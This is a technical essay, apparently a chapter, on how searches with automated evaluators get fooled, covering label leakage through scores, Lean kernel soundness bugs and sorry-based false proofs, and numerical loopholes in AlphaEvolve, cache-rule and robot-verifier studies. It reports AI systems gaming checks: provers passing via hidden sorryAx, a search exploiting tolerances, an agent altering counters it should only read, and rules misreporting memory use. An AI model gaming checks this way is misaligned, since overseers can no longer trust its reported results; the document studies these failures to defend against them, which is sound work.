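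Hiding the labels isn't always enough, because scores can reveal them. Akhbari describes agents that submitted both possible labels for a hidden example and compared the two scores to learn the right one. If an evaluator holds 200 yes/no labels and returns the accuracy of each submission, changing one answer raises or lowers the accuracy by half a percentage point, which reveals that label. About 200 submissions therefore reveal every label, and the next one scores 100%. A blind search of 200 random submissions would reach only about 60%, and neither method would do better than chance on new examples.

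The size of the search budget can therefore be a poor measure of the danger. If a generator that cannot see the check produces an exploit once in 10,000 draws, a best-of-100 search has a 1% chance of including one. If a generator that can read the check produces one in every five draws, a best-of-4 search has a 59% chance. By the KL formula given earlier, the first search applies 3.6 nats of selection pressure and the second only 0.6. A small budget protects against rare exploits, but it gives little protection if the generator can read the check and target its flaws. Concealing the check makes such targeting harder but does not prevent exploits that the generator would have produced anyway.

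Evolutionary search lies between the two. The generator may never see the evaluator, but each high-scoring parent in the prompt is evidence of what the evaluator rewards, including its mistakes. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) says the risk of exploits is especially acute when agents can inspect and modify the evaluation code. Its system, Vesper, has a separate agent read each candidate that passes, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. AlphaEvolve's developers use a critique agent to look for loopholes before the search begins, giving it a prompt that lists known patterns. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the agent caught common loopholes, but new ones still often emerged during the runs.

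### Objections to the four classes

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's original proposal, argues that the regressional mechanism isn't Goodhart's law. If higher scores still mean higher quality on average, the score was already an imperfect measure before selection, and it is no worse at the top of the range. The post suggests reserving the name for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation.

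The Gaussian example partly supports this. Quality rises on average by half a point for each extra point of score, however high the score, so the score doesn't become misleading at high values. But the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 over all outputs to 0.30 within the top 1% of scores. Goodhart's original wording was about statistical regularities, and this correlation is a regularity that weakens under selection. The post mentions this effect but says Garrabrant probably didn't have it in mind. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* takes a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, which covers only cases where optimising the score lowers true performance. That never happens in the Gaussian model.

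The regressional case is a useful baseline. It predicts how far the selected output's quality will fall short of its score, and that quality will still rise as the search budget grows. A user who measures falling quality instead knows to look for another cause, which is how Gao and colleagues used the baseline.

The post also calls the adversarial class too broad and notes that it is defined by agents, while the others are mostly defined by statistics. This makes it hard to show that the four classes don't overlap or that they cover every case. The post suggests distinguishing scores whose maximum is in the wrong place from scores that reward the wrong intermediate steps. Only the maximum matters for best-of-N, because it compares finished outputs. An evolutionary search can have both problems, since it may discard programs that would have led to a good one.

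In a reply, Manheim accepts that the adversarial class was less clear than the rest. He says his later work treats every multi-agent failure as a single-agent failure caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. The cases above fit that view. An agent that learns hidden labels from the scores and a program that redefines "equals" exploit different weaknesses, but either could come from a generator that targets the check or from one that finds the exploit by chance. For a search, it is clearer to ask separately how the score went wrong and how much information the generator had about the check. The second question can be tested without assuming anything about goals, by running the generator with and without access to the check and comparing how often it produces exploits.

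Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the mechanisms often occur together, and one feature of a score can fit several classes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model's preference for long answers, which could fit two. The preference is extremal if longer answers really were better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length, and causal if length and quality were correlated only because informative answers tend to be both long and good.

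In the second case, suppose that length is informativeness plus padding, with equal variances, and that quality depends on informativeness alone. If the reward model scores only length, best-of-100 finds an answer with a score of 3.55 and a quality of 1.77, the same as in the regressional example. That answer has more padding than average, but also more information. If an evolutionary search instead starts from an average answer and only adds padding until the score reaches 3.55, the quality stays at 0. Both searches use the same flawed reward model, but only the second shows the full causal failure.

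This explains an apparent disagreement between the two papers. Gao and colleagues describe causal failure under selection, but expect it to look much like regressional failure in their experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selecting on a mistaken causal model produces regressional or extremal failure, and that causal failure requires an intervention. The numbers are consistent with both accounts of what selection does, and the papers differ over what to call it.

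The overlap therefore makes it hard to put each flawed score into one class. It matters less for explaining why a particular output won, because experiments can distinguish the mechanisms. Padding an ordinary answer and scoring it again tests for the causal mechanism. Having people rate the winners at increasing search budgets tests for the extremal mechanism, which makes the ratings fall as the budget grows. The two also need different remedies. A cap on length keeps the search out of the region where long answers get worse, but it doesn't stop padding below the cap. Comparing only answers of equal length prevents both problems, but it ignores any information length gives about quality.

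## Exact checkers and what a pass proves

Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure all need outputs that score better than they deserve. If "deserve" means having the stated property, an exact checker never passes such an output. The argument has three premises:

1. The check is sound, meaning that it accepts an output only if the output has the stated property.
2. The program that runs is that check, with no bug that makes it accept more.
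3. The search counts an output as accepted only if this program accepted that output for that property.

Every output the search accepts therefore has the stated property. This holds for any search budget and any generator, even one that is weak, has access to the checker's source code, or produces only attempts to cheat. In Iyengar's formula for resampling, f is zero, so the ceiling τp/s is 1. A bigger budget then only raises the chance of finding a correct output.

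Kang and Kim (2026) prove a version of this in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* for a loop in which a proposer offers candidates one by one and a test that always finishes checks each of them. The loop answers "yes" at the first success and "no" when its budget runs out. A "yes" is always correct, whatever the proposer, so the loop can be wrong only when it answers "no". If no algorithm can decide which problems have an answer, as with provability in ordinary mathematics, the loop wrongly answers "no" on infinitely many problems, and neither a better proposer nor a larger computable budget can change that. A failed search for a proof is therefore weak evidence that no proof exists.

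### A check in whole numbers

*The Equational Theories Project* by Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) used a simple exact checker for part of its work. The project took 4,694 equations that an operation ◇ might satisfy, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and determined for each pair whether the first implies the second. One way to refute an implication is to find a finite multiplication table that satisfies the first equation but not the second.

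A two-by-two table is enough to refute the claim that every commutative operation is associative. It defines x ◇ y on the numbers 0 and 1 as 0 if x and y are both 1, and as 1 otherwise. The order of x and y makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1. A program can confirm this by looking up a few entries. It tries every combination of values and compares whole numbers, so it has no untested cases and no rounding.

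Finding a table can be much harder than checking one. There are 16 tables on two elements, 19,683 on three and about 4.3 billion on four. A search can use any shortcut or guess, because the check doesn't depend on where a table came from.

Of the roughly 22 million implications, 13.9 million are false. For 820 or 822 of the false ones, every finite table that satisfies the first equation also satisfies the second, so only an infinite structure can refute them. A search through finite tables would run forever on these, even if the checker made no errors. The count is uncertain because the participants could neither prove nor refute one implication and its mirror image for finite tables.

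### What Lean checks

The project validated its results in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In Lean, a statement is a *type* and a proof is an expression of that type. If f is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A, then the expression "f a" is a proof of B. To accept it, Lean checks that f has the type "A implies B" and that a has the type A. A long proof is many such expressions nested together. In the formal description in Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, an expression has one of only six forms, and a short list of rules determines its type.

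The part of Lean that applies these rules is the *kernel*. People and language models usually write *tactics* rather than full proof expressions. Tactics are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", which other parts of Lean turn into an expression. According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel only checks the result, so bugs in tactics don't threaten soundness. If a faulty tactic builds a faulty expression, the kernel rejects it. In principle, the parser, tactics, compiler and editor can therefore be large and complicated without adding to what a user must trust to rule out a false proof.

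A proof can also rest on *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one, and `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they are grouped together. Anyone can add more axioms, including false ones. The placeholder `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and the kernel treats it as an axiom called `sorryAx`.

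Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The ticks appear even if the theorem uses a lemma whose proof is `sorry`. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, no part of the proof is missing.

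### A gap that nobody had noticed

Formal checking can catch an error even if nobody suspects one. *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples* (van Doorn, Li and Tang, 2026) solves a problem of Paul Erdős. The problem is to find how many of any m positive integers we can always pair with different multiples in an open interval twice as long as the largest integer. Erdős and Surányi proved in 1959 that the answer is at least √m. The exact answer is the smaller of m and 2√m rounded up, so for 100 integers it is 20.

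ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 Pro, proposed the strategy. The proof of the lower bound splits the interval into two halves. It assigns each integer a the pair (u, u + a), where u is the largest multiple of a in the lower half and u + a lies in the upper half. The two members differ by a, so different integers get different pairs. If a group of k integers has L multiples in the lower half and R in the upper half, there are only L × R possible pairs, so k is at most L × R. Therefore L + R is at least 2√k, and a standard theorem on matchings then gives the lower bound.

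The assignment needs a change if the interval begins at a multiple of the largest integer. ChatGPT's draft proposed a change that could give two integers the same pair, which makes the counting argument fail. The mathematicians gave the draft to Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, which produced a complete Lean proof of 1,116 lines. They noticed the gap in the draft only afterwards, and were confused because the formal proof was already finished. When they translated the Lean proof into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty assignment with a correct one, which sorts the integers into three types and uses a different pair for each type.

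The result depended on both the kernel and the prover. The proof needs the step "different integers get different pairs", and the kernel would have rejected the file without a valid proof of that step, regardless of the prover or the number of attempts. But the prover supplied the repair, and a weaker one might have returned nothing.

### Passes that the kernel never gave

All of this assumes that the program implements the ideal checker and that the search records its result correctly, but both assumptions have failed in practice.

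*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an early failure involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, `apply?` could report success for a theorem that had not passed the kernel in the ordinary way. Lean had inserted a placeholder, and under certain conditions it didn't show the usual warning about `sorry`. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model for theorem proving, depended on this bug. One was for miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, and two were for PutnamBench, which uses undergraduate competition problems.

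The evaluation recorded a pass that the kernel hadn't given, so the kernel made no error here. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are too few to support a claim about every loophole, but they do show that a model can produce a checker exploit without being asked to, and a search over its outputs will then sometimes select it.

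Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, counted such proofs at different search budgets. They compared independent sampling with a tree search, which drafts proof plans in words, has the model write Lean proofs for each plan, and returns more often to plans that scored well. Part of a plan's score is the share of its proofs that compile without a visible `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang then listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. On PutnamBench, some proofs by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 turned out to rest on `sorryAx`, and the audit removed them:

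| Search method | 32 attempts per problem | 128 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 4 | 8 |
| Tree search | 11 | 19 |

With an exact checker, every entry would be zero at any budget. These numbers are large for this benchmark, where another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, solved 26 of the 659 problems with the same tree search at 32 attempts.

The counts show that compiling and scanning for the word `sorry` isn't an exact check. The tree search could plausibly make the problem worse, because a false pass raises the score of its plan and draws more attempts to that plan. But Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference to the search method, and the counts alone can't establish the cause.

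### Trusting the compiler

Some proofs pass because they rely on more than Lean's kernel. Suppose proving a theorem requires a long calculation, such as testing every number below a million. The kernel can do the calculation itself, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead uses Lean's compiler to turn the calculation into machine code, runs that code, and adds the result as an axiom.

The user must then trust the compiler as well. Library authors can also supply fast replacements for slow functions, which the compiled code then uses. If a replacement gives a different answer from the original, someone can use the disagreement to prove a falsehood. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, compiler bugs and faulty replacements have both led to proofs of `False`, the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from `False`, so once the system accepts such a proof, passing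 its check no longer shows that a statement is true.

Banning `native_decide` rejects many correct proofs along with the few exploits. GasStationManager (2025), in *Automated verification of native_decide*, notes that Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 all produce proofs that use the tactic, and that most of these uses are benign. GasStationManager proposes accepting a `native_decide` step if an AI system can find a second proof of the same goal without it. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each calculation, so an audit shows which results are taken on trust.

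### Bugs in the kernel itself

Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its release history. His earlier work proved that the logic is consistent, assuming standard set theory with some additional large infinite sets. Lean 4 kept the kernel but added features for speed, including arithmetic on very large numbers and new kinds of data types. These additions introduced some soundness bugs, and the consistency proof no longer applies directly.

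In the summer of 2026, people found several more such bugs, often with the help of AI. Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that Lean's developers fixed in July. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* in the Lean Language Reference, hostile code could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but only if the code ran in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

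The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The kernel accepted Kumar's invalid proof because of a failure to check part of certain data types that refer to themselves through other types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to the developers' account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

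Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three further routes to `False`. *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, in the Lean Language Reference, lists the fixes:

- The kernel remembered earlier answers about which expressions are equal, and combined them in a way that could change later answers.
- A test of whether an expression is a statement answered "no" when it should have rejected the expression altogether, and this switched off a safeguard.
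- A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data.

Such faults can also occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text. Because of this bug, Lean 4.33.1 displayed a meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The security company found the bug while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

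These cases don't show how often an ordinary proof search would hit a kernel bug. According to the release notes for the following version, *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* in the Lean Language Reference, Selsam's three bugs all need a deliberately constructed input and matter for proofs from an untrusted source. A language model may well be such a source, since Lean's guide to validation counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with deliberately deceptive code.

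Even a rare bug can matter if correct proofs are rare too. Suppose one draw in a million exploits a bug. If the model solves a problem in one draw out of ten, about one pass in 100,000 is false, but if it solves the problem in one draw out of a million, about half the passes are false. If the statement has no proof, every pass is false, and a large enough search will eventually produce a false pass. A solution to a famous open problem therefore calls for a closer look at the checker than a solution to a routine exercise does.

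### Remedies and what they still trust

The obvious reply is to check the proof again in a way that doesn't repeat the first mistake. Several tools do this, and each leaves something to trust:

| Remedy | What it adds | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom listing | Reveals `sorry`, added axioms and compiled calculations | The kernel, and that no imported code has tampered with Lean |
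| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel | The kernel, the format of the stored files, and that no code changed what the statement means |
| SafeVerify | Compares the proved statements with a target file and allows only the standard axioms | The kernel, the target file and the compiled files |
| comparator | Builds the proof in isolation, then checks its statement, axioms and proof outside | The isolation, the tool itself, the statement file and the kernel |
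| A second kernel | Applies the rules with separately written code | That no proof gets past both kernels |

Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, describes SafeVerify as largely an adaptation of lean4checker. SafeVerify compares a submitted proof with a target file because a search could otherwise change the theorem into an easier one. This comparison can't establish that the target file states what the user meant.

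Comparator protects against hostile code more thoroughly. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, it builds the trusted statement file and the proposed proof file, each in a *sandbox* that restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports both to a plain format, confirms that the statements match, checks the axioms, and replays the proof through the kernel. It can also run nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

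Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but doubt that it covers faults such as the `apply?` bug. The steps above suggest that it should catch the known form of that bug. If the theorem is missing from the exported file, comparator has nothing to match with the trusted statement. If the theorem is present but depends on `sorryAx`, the axiom check fails. The bug in nested data types is a better example of what comparator can miss, because the bad proof was still intact after export and the official kernel accepted it.

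Comparator also assumes that nobody has compiled the proposed proof on the same system beforehand, since hostile code could have altered the trusted statement. Alexeev and Rute (2025), two users on Lean's discussion forum, question whether people can meet its conditions. Alexeev often works on a proof for a long time before finishing it, so he has probably compiled it already. A search makes the conditions harder to meet, because it may compile thousands of candidates before one passes. The safest course is to copy the winning proof to a machine that has never run any of the candidates.

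If a search stops at the first pass and a later audit rejects that proof, the problem remains unsolved, although further draws might have solved it. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) avoid this by running SafeVerify on every proof the model submits. If SafeVerify rejects one, the model gets the feedback and continues. Some accepted attempts ran for up to 95 hours, so an early false pass would have cut off much useful searching.

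A second kernel helps only if it doesn't share the first one's fault. Nanoda rejected both known exploits of the equality bug, and the memory bug didn't affect it because it doesn't run on Lean's own software. But it accepted the bogus proof that used the faulty test for statements. The developers believe that Carneiro's independent checker, Lean4Lean, doesn't have that fault. But Lean4Lean is a Lean program, so faults in Lean's memory management could affect it.

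Two kernels with different bugs can also accept the same wrong proof. Nanoda didn't have the bug behind the Collatz disproof, but *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in the Lean Language Reference reports that Kumar showed one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. If each kernel accepted one wrong proof in a million, and the errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. That estimate may be reasonable for a blind search, but not for an informed search, which can combine the two exploits on purpose.

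Using more kernels still makes an exploit harder to build and helps people find bugs. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The Lean Kernel Arena runs many checkers on the same valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept. The extra check also takes little time compared with a long search. Lean4Lean takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel, and a search needs it only for proofs that have already passed.

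Lean's developers have also made the kernel stricter. It now checks some rules that it generates itself and used to accept unchecked, and by default it rejects numbers that take more than 128 megabytes to store. This limit can make the kernel reject a correct proof that needs a larger number, but users can raise it.

Carneiro's longer-term answer is to prove a kernel correct. He wrote Lean4Lean in Lean to state and prove theorems about its code, and this work has uncovered one soundness bug in the official kernel. So far the proofs cover only parts of the checker. The largest theoretical gap is in the rules for *inductive types*, the self-referential data types whose handling let the Collatz disproof through.

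## Scores that are computed but approximate

Once Lean's developers fix a kernel bug, the kernel is an exact checker again, but many scores are approximate even when the evaluator's code has no bugs. For example, an evaluator may have to estimate an area from sample points or predict a robot's movements with a physics simulator.

Such a score often gives the same output the same wrong number every time. Write the score of an output x as

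U(x) = V(x) + B(x) + E,

where V(x) is its quality, B(x) is the error that the procedure makes on x in every run, and E is the part of the error that changes between runs. Averaging k independent runs divides the variance of E by k but doesn't change B(x). If the score is deterministic, E is zero, and a hundred runs give the same number a hundred times. Scoring the winner again, which removed the bias in the earlier Gaussian example, therefore helps with a deterministic score only if the second score comes from a different procedure.

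Some of the clearest cases come from the 67 mathematical problems on which Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the rest. The team also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Terence Tao, one of the four authors, describes some of these loopholes and how the team closed them in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025).

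### Nearly equal distances

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Rounding makes exact equality tests on computed distances unreliable, so the team's first verifier accepted distances that agreed to high precision. Tao reports that AlphaEvolve quickly placed many of the points in almost the same location.

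Eight points on a circle show why this works. Four lie within 10⁻¹² of one end of a diameter and four within 10⁻¹² of the other end, and together they form a convex polygon. Any two points at the same end are at most 2 × 10⁻¹² apart, so their distances from any vertex at the opposite end differ by at most that much. A verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore passes all eight vertices, although the polygon is no evidence either way on Erdős's question.

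A score that checks whether distances between vertices agree within a tolerance can suffer extremal failure. Close agreement is informative when the vertices are well apart, but not when the sides are shorter than the tolerance. Rerunning the score does not reveal the problem, because it computes the same distances from the same coordinates. A stricter tolerance does not fix it either, because a search can still meet it by clustering the vertices more tightly, at least until the computer can no longer tell the points apart.

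Georgiev and colleagues closed the loophole by changing the score. They scaled each polygon to a diameter of 1 and divided the error at each vertex by the square of the shortest side, so a side of 10⁻¹² multiplies the error by 10²⁴. With this score, AlphaEvolve found known polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, but none in which every vertex is equidistant from four.

A tolerance can also matter when nothing is degenerate. In another of Erdős's problems, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from about 0.380927 to 0.380924. An evaluator error of more than three millionths could by itself produce an apparent improvement of that size. That would be regressional failure, since the search keeps the candidate with the most favourable error.

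### Constraints tested at sample points

Suppose a search may choose the number c in the function

f(x) = 1 − c + c × cos(20πx)

and has to make the average of f between 0 and 1 as small as possible, while f stays non-negative throughout. The cosine averages zero over this range, so the average of f is 1 − c. The cosine's lowest value is −1, so the lowest value of f is 1 − 2c. The constraint therefore allows c up to 0.5, and the smallest valid average is 0.5.

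An evaluator could instead calculate the average correctly but test the constraint only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The cosine equals 1 at all eleven points, so f also equals 1 there for any c. With c = 100, the function passes with an average of −99, although it drops to −199 halfway between the grid points. Increasing c improves the score without limit.

Running the test again gives the same eleven values. A grid with half the spacing detects the negative values of this function, but misses them if the cosine term is changed to cos(40πx). Random test points are better at detecting gross violations. With c = 100, f is non-negative on only 4.5% of the range, so eleven random points would almost certainly include one where f is negative. With c = 0.51, f is negative on about 9% of the range, and eleven random points miss this 36% of the time. Repeating the random test helps because each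 run draws new points, which makes its error independent of earlier runs.

A blind search finds this loophole when it reaches functions that vary a lot between the test points, which is extremal failure. An informed search can also use the scores to infer where the test points are and aim between them, which has the same effect as adversarial failure. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, one evolved program may try millions of constructions, so it has many chances to do either.

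The search failed in much this way on the first problem the team attempted, which was to find a function that overlaps strongly with a shifted copy of itself for every shift between 0 and 1. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed 0.411. If a problem has no known upper bound, a false score might be mistaken for a discovery.

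Georgiev and colleagues would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes if they tried the problem again, a set-up that improved the earlier bounds in related problems. The restriction helps because the overlap between such a function and its shifted copy changes linearly between consecutive whole-step shifts. The minimum overlap must therefore occur at a whole-step shift or at an end of the range, so only those shifts need testing. The drawback is that a good answer may need very many steps, and one of the team's improved bounds uses a function with 50,000.

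An evaluator can also miss errors that occur between sampled times. In the moving sofa problem, the goal is to find the largest flat shape that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve describes the shape's path as a list of positions. If the evaluator tests only those positions, part of the sofa can cut through the wall while moving from one to the next. Tao compares this to "clipping", the fault that lets objects pass through walls in video games. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stay inside the corridor at all times.

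### Figures that the candidate supplies

An evaluator may also rely on a number supplied by the candidate. In *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote rules for deciding what to remove from a full cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. An evolutionary search ran for fifty rounds and scored each rule by its hit rate, the share of requests that the cache can answer. The simulator used each rule's own figure for the memory its records took up per stored object. Several rules, including the highest-scoring one, gave this figure as 16 bytes but used up to 40. The simulator then let in more objects than the cache could hold, which raised the hit rate.

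The advantage is larger for smaller objects. Suppose a cache has room for a million bytes and each object takes 100. With the reported 16 bytes of records per object, 8,620 objects fit, but if the records take 40 bytes each, those objects take up about 1.2 million bytes, a fifth over the limit. For objects of 4,096 bytes, the excess is only 0.6%.

This is causal failure, because the false figure raises the score without improving the rule's choice of what to remove. The figure is part of the program, so neither running it again nor simulating the requests more accurately would correct it.

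After Dwivedula and colleagues fixed the bugs by hand, the best rule still improved on FIFO, which removes the oldest object, by 1.2% to 13.66%. That is comparable to several rules designed by people. The researchers also gave the task to a coding agent that could inspect and edit the simulator's code. In four of ten attempts, the agent's rule changed internal counters that it should only have read.

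The obvious remedy is for the evaluator to measure memory use itself. Restricting what the model may write also prevents misreporting, but it can leave little room for improvement. In one trial, an existing rule picked eight objects and the model's code only chose among them. When the existing rule was LRU, which removes the least recently used object, the evolved version beat FIFO by 0.05% to 7.76%, compared with 0.04% to 7.53% for LRU alone. Vulcan is a compromise, in which the model writes the whole decision rule while trusted code keeps the records and supplies the statistics. On some workloads, its rules had miss rates as low as half those of the rules they were compared with.

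### A simulator with the wrong physics

A simulator's error can be much harder to find than a false memory figure, because it may affect every prediction slightly. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced such errors on purpose in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on 60 simulated tasks with safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand.

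At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements, with N between 1 and 75. A verifier simulated five control steps of each sequence and scored it half on safety and half on progress. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence. Because the robot was also simulated, a perfect verifier could use the same physics. Of the three faulty verifiers, one added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

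Averaging repeated simulations would reduce the position errors if the simulator drew new ones each time. It wouldn't correct the simulated arm's response, which is wrong in every run. Both kinds of error can lead to regressional failure, because the highest-scoring of 75 candidates tends to be one whose simulated score is too high. Wrong physics can also cause extremal failure if a larger search finds movements that the simulator predicts especially badly.

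| Tasks | Verifier's error | N | Finished safely | Violated a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | None | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 | All three, pooled | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Human safety, highest difficulty | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, lowest difficulty | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
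| Handing over a soda can | Object positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana | Arm responds too weakly | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Searching with a faulty verifier was still better overall than not searching. It gave about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safely finished tasks, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. Even the gain in safely finished tasks is uncertain, because it is 3.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, assuming the episodes are independent.

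The four lower rows are weaker evidence because Khattar and colleagues chose them after seeing the results. Each task had only ten episodes per setting, so the fall for the soda can is from five successes to one. The human-safety result is firmer, because safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, with 18 repetitions per task instead of ten. The obstacle result became weaker in the same comparison.

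In both of these groups, the verifier's average score for the chosen movements also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so they aren't simple cases of quality falling as the score rises. The obstacle tasks with position errors are a better example. Over the same range, their average predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the true score of the same movements fell from 0.023 to 0.022 and safe completion from 32% to 20%.

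Regressional failure alone would shrink the gains but not reverse them, which is consistent with the pooled result. The declines in particular tasks suggest another mechanism, though with so few episodes some may be due to chance.

Discarding every movement that the verifier predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues tested this filter on saved decisions with position errors. It chose a movement that looked safe but broke a safety rule in 95 decisions at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75. Part of that rise may come from including more of the difficult situations at N = 75. The count leaves out 268 decisions at N = 5 because no candidate looked safe, but it leaves out none at N = 75.

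Choosing at random among the candidates, with better odds for higher scores, helped somewhat. It makes the search less dependent on a single score that may be too high. For the arm that responds too weakly, the best setting raised safe completion at N = 75 from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gain was similar for the arm that responds too strongly and smaller for the position errors. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because picking the best of four settings on the same tasks favors settings whose noisy scores happened to be high.

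Another remedy was to refit the weights of safety and progress. This helped on the human-safety tasks in the table but made both measures worse across the tasks with the weakly responding arm. For the position errors, refitting set the weight on safety to zero, and violations rose slightly.

### Repairs and what they cost

Mathematical scores allow more thorough fixes than a robot simulator does, because they measure a property of the object itself rather than of an uncertain physical world. Tao recommends replacing ordinary floating-point numbers with exact or interval arithmetic, and using worst-case bounds wherever a measurement is uncertain. He adds that designing a verifier without loopholes takes considerable human effort.

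Exact arithmetic may limit what the search can find. In one problem, the score is the number of point-line pairs in which the point lies on the line. Rounded arithmetic can't settle whether a point is exactly on a line, so the team gave the points whole-number coordinates and the lines fractional slopes and intercepts. This made every count exact, but some arrangements can't be represented this way, so the search could never find them.

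A safety margin keeps the approximate calculation but makes it err only by rejecting. In the cosine example, f can't change faster than 20πc per unit of x. Every x is within half a grid step of a tested point, so f(x) can be lower than the value there by at most 20πc times half a step. The evaluator can require each tested value to be at least this large. Every function that passes is then non-negative everywhere, apart from rounding, but the evaluator also rejects some valid ones:

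| Points tested | Largest c accepted | Smallest average accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.318 | 0.682 |
| 101 | 0.432 | 0.568 |
| 1,001 | 0.492 | 0.508 |

The true limits are 0.5 and 0.5, so using about a hundred times as many test points recovers most of the loss. A faster oscillation no longer helps, because its steeper slope requires a larger margin. The evaluator must compute the slope itself, because accepting the candidate's own figure would give it the same weakness as the cache simulator.

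However, a candidate can safely choose some settings. Tao reports that letting AlphaEvolve choose how finely to divide an integral worked well, as long as the score used a conservative estimate of the resulting error. A coarse division then can't inflate a candidate's score.

For the three-dimensional sofa problem, Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape as 1.84, but can guarantee only 1.81. The guaranteed volume is still larger than the estimated volumes of the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77. Because the margin between the estimate and the guarantee is 0.03, an estimated improvement of 0.02 would have been too small to confirm this way.

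Cruder margins can rule out more valid solutions. In a search for seven cylinders that all touch each other, numerical errors could give nearly parallel cylinders good scores, so the evaluator required the contacts to lie inside a fixed cube. It would have rejected a valid solution with a contact outside the cube.

An independent final check helps only if it doesn't make the same errors as the score. One team computed the total area of overlapping triangles with a geometry library, then validated the results by sampling many points. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, the verifier shares no code with the solver and recomputes the sum of the radii instead of accepting the solver's total. This check takes very little computation, since even 114 circles have only 6,441 pairs to compare.

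Google Research's *AI as a research partner* sets a higher standard for mathematical results, requiring either a proof of correctness that a computer can confirm without human help or certification by an expert.

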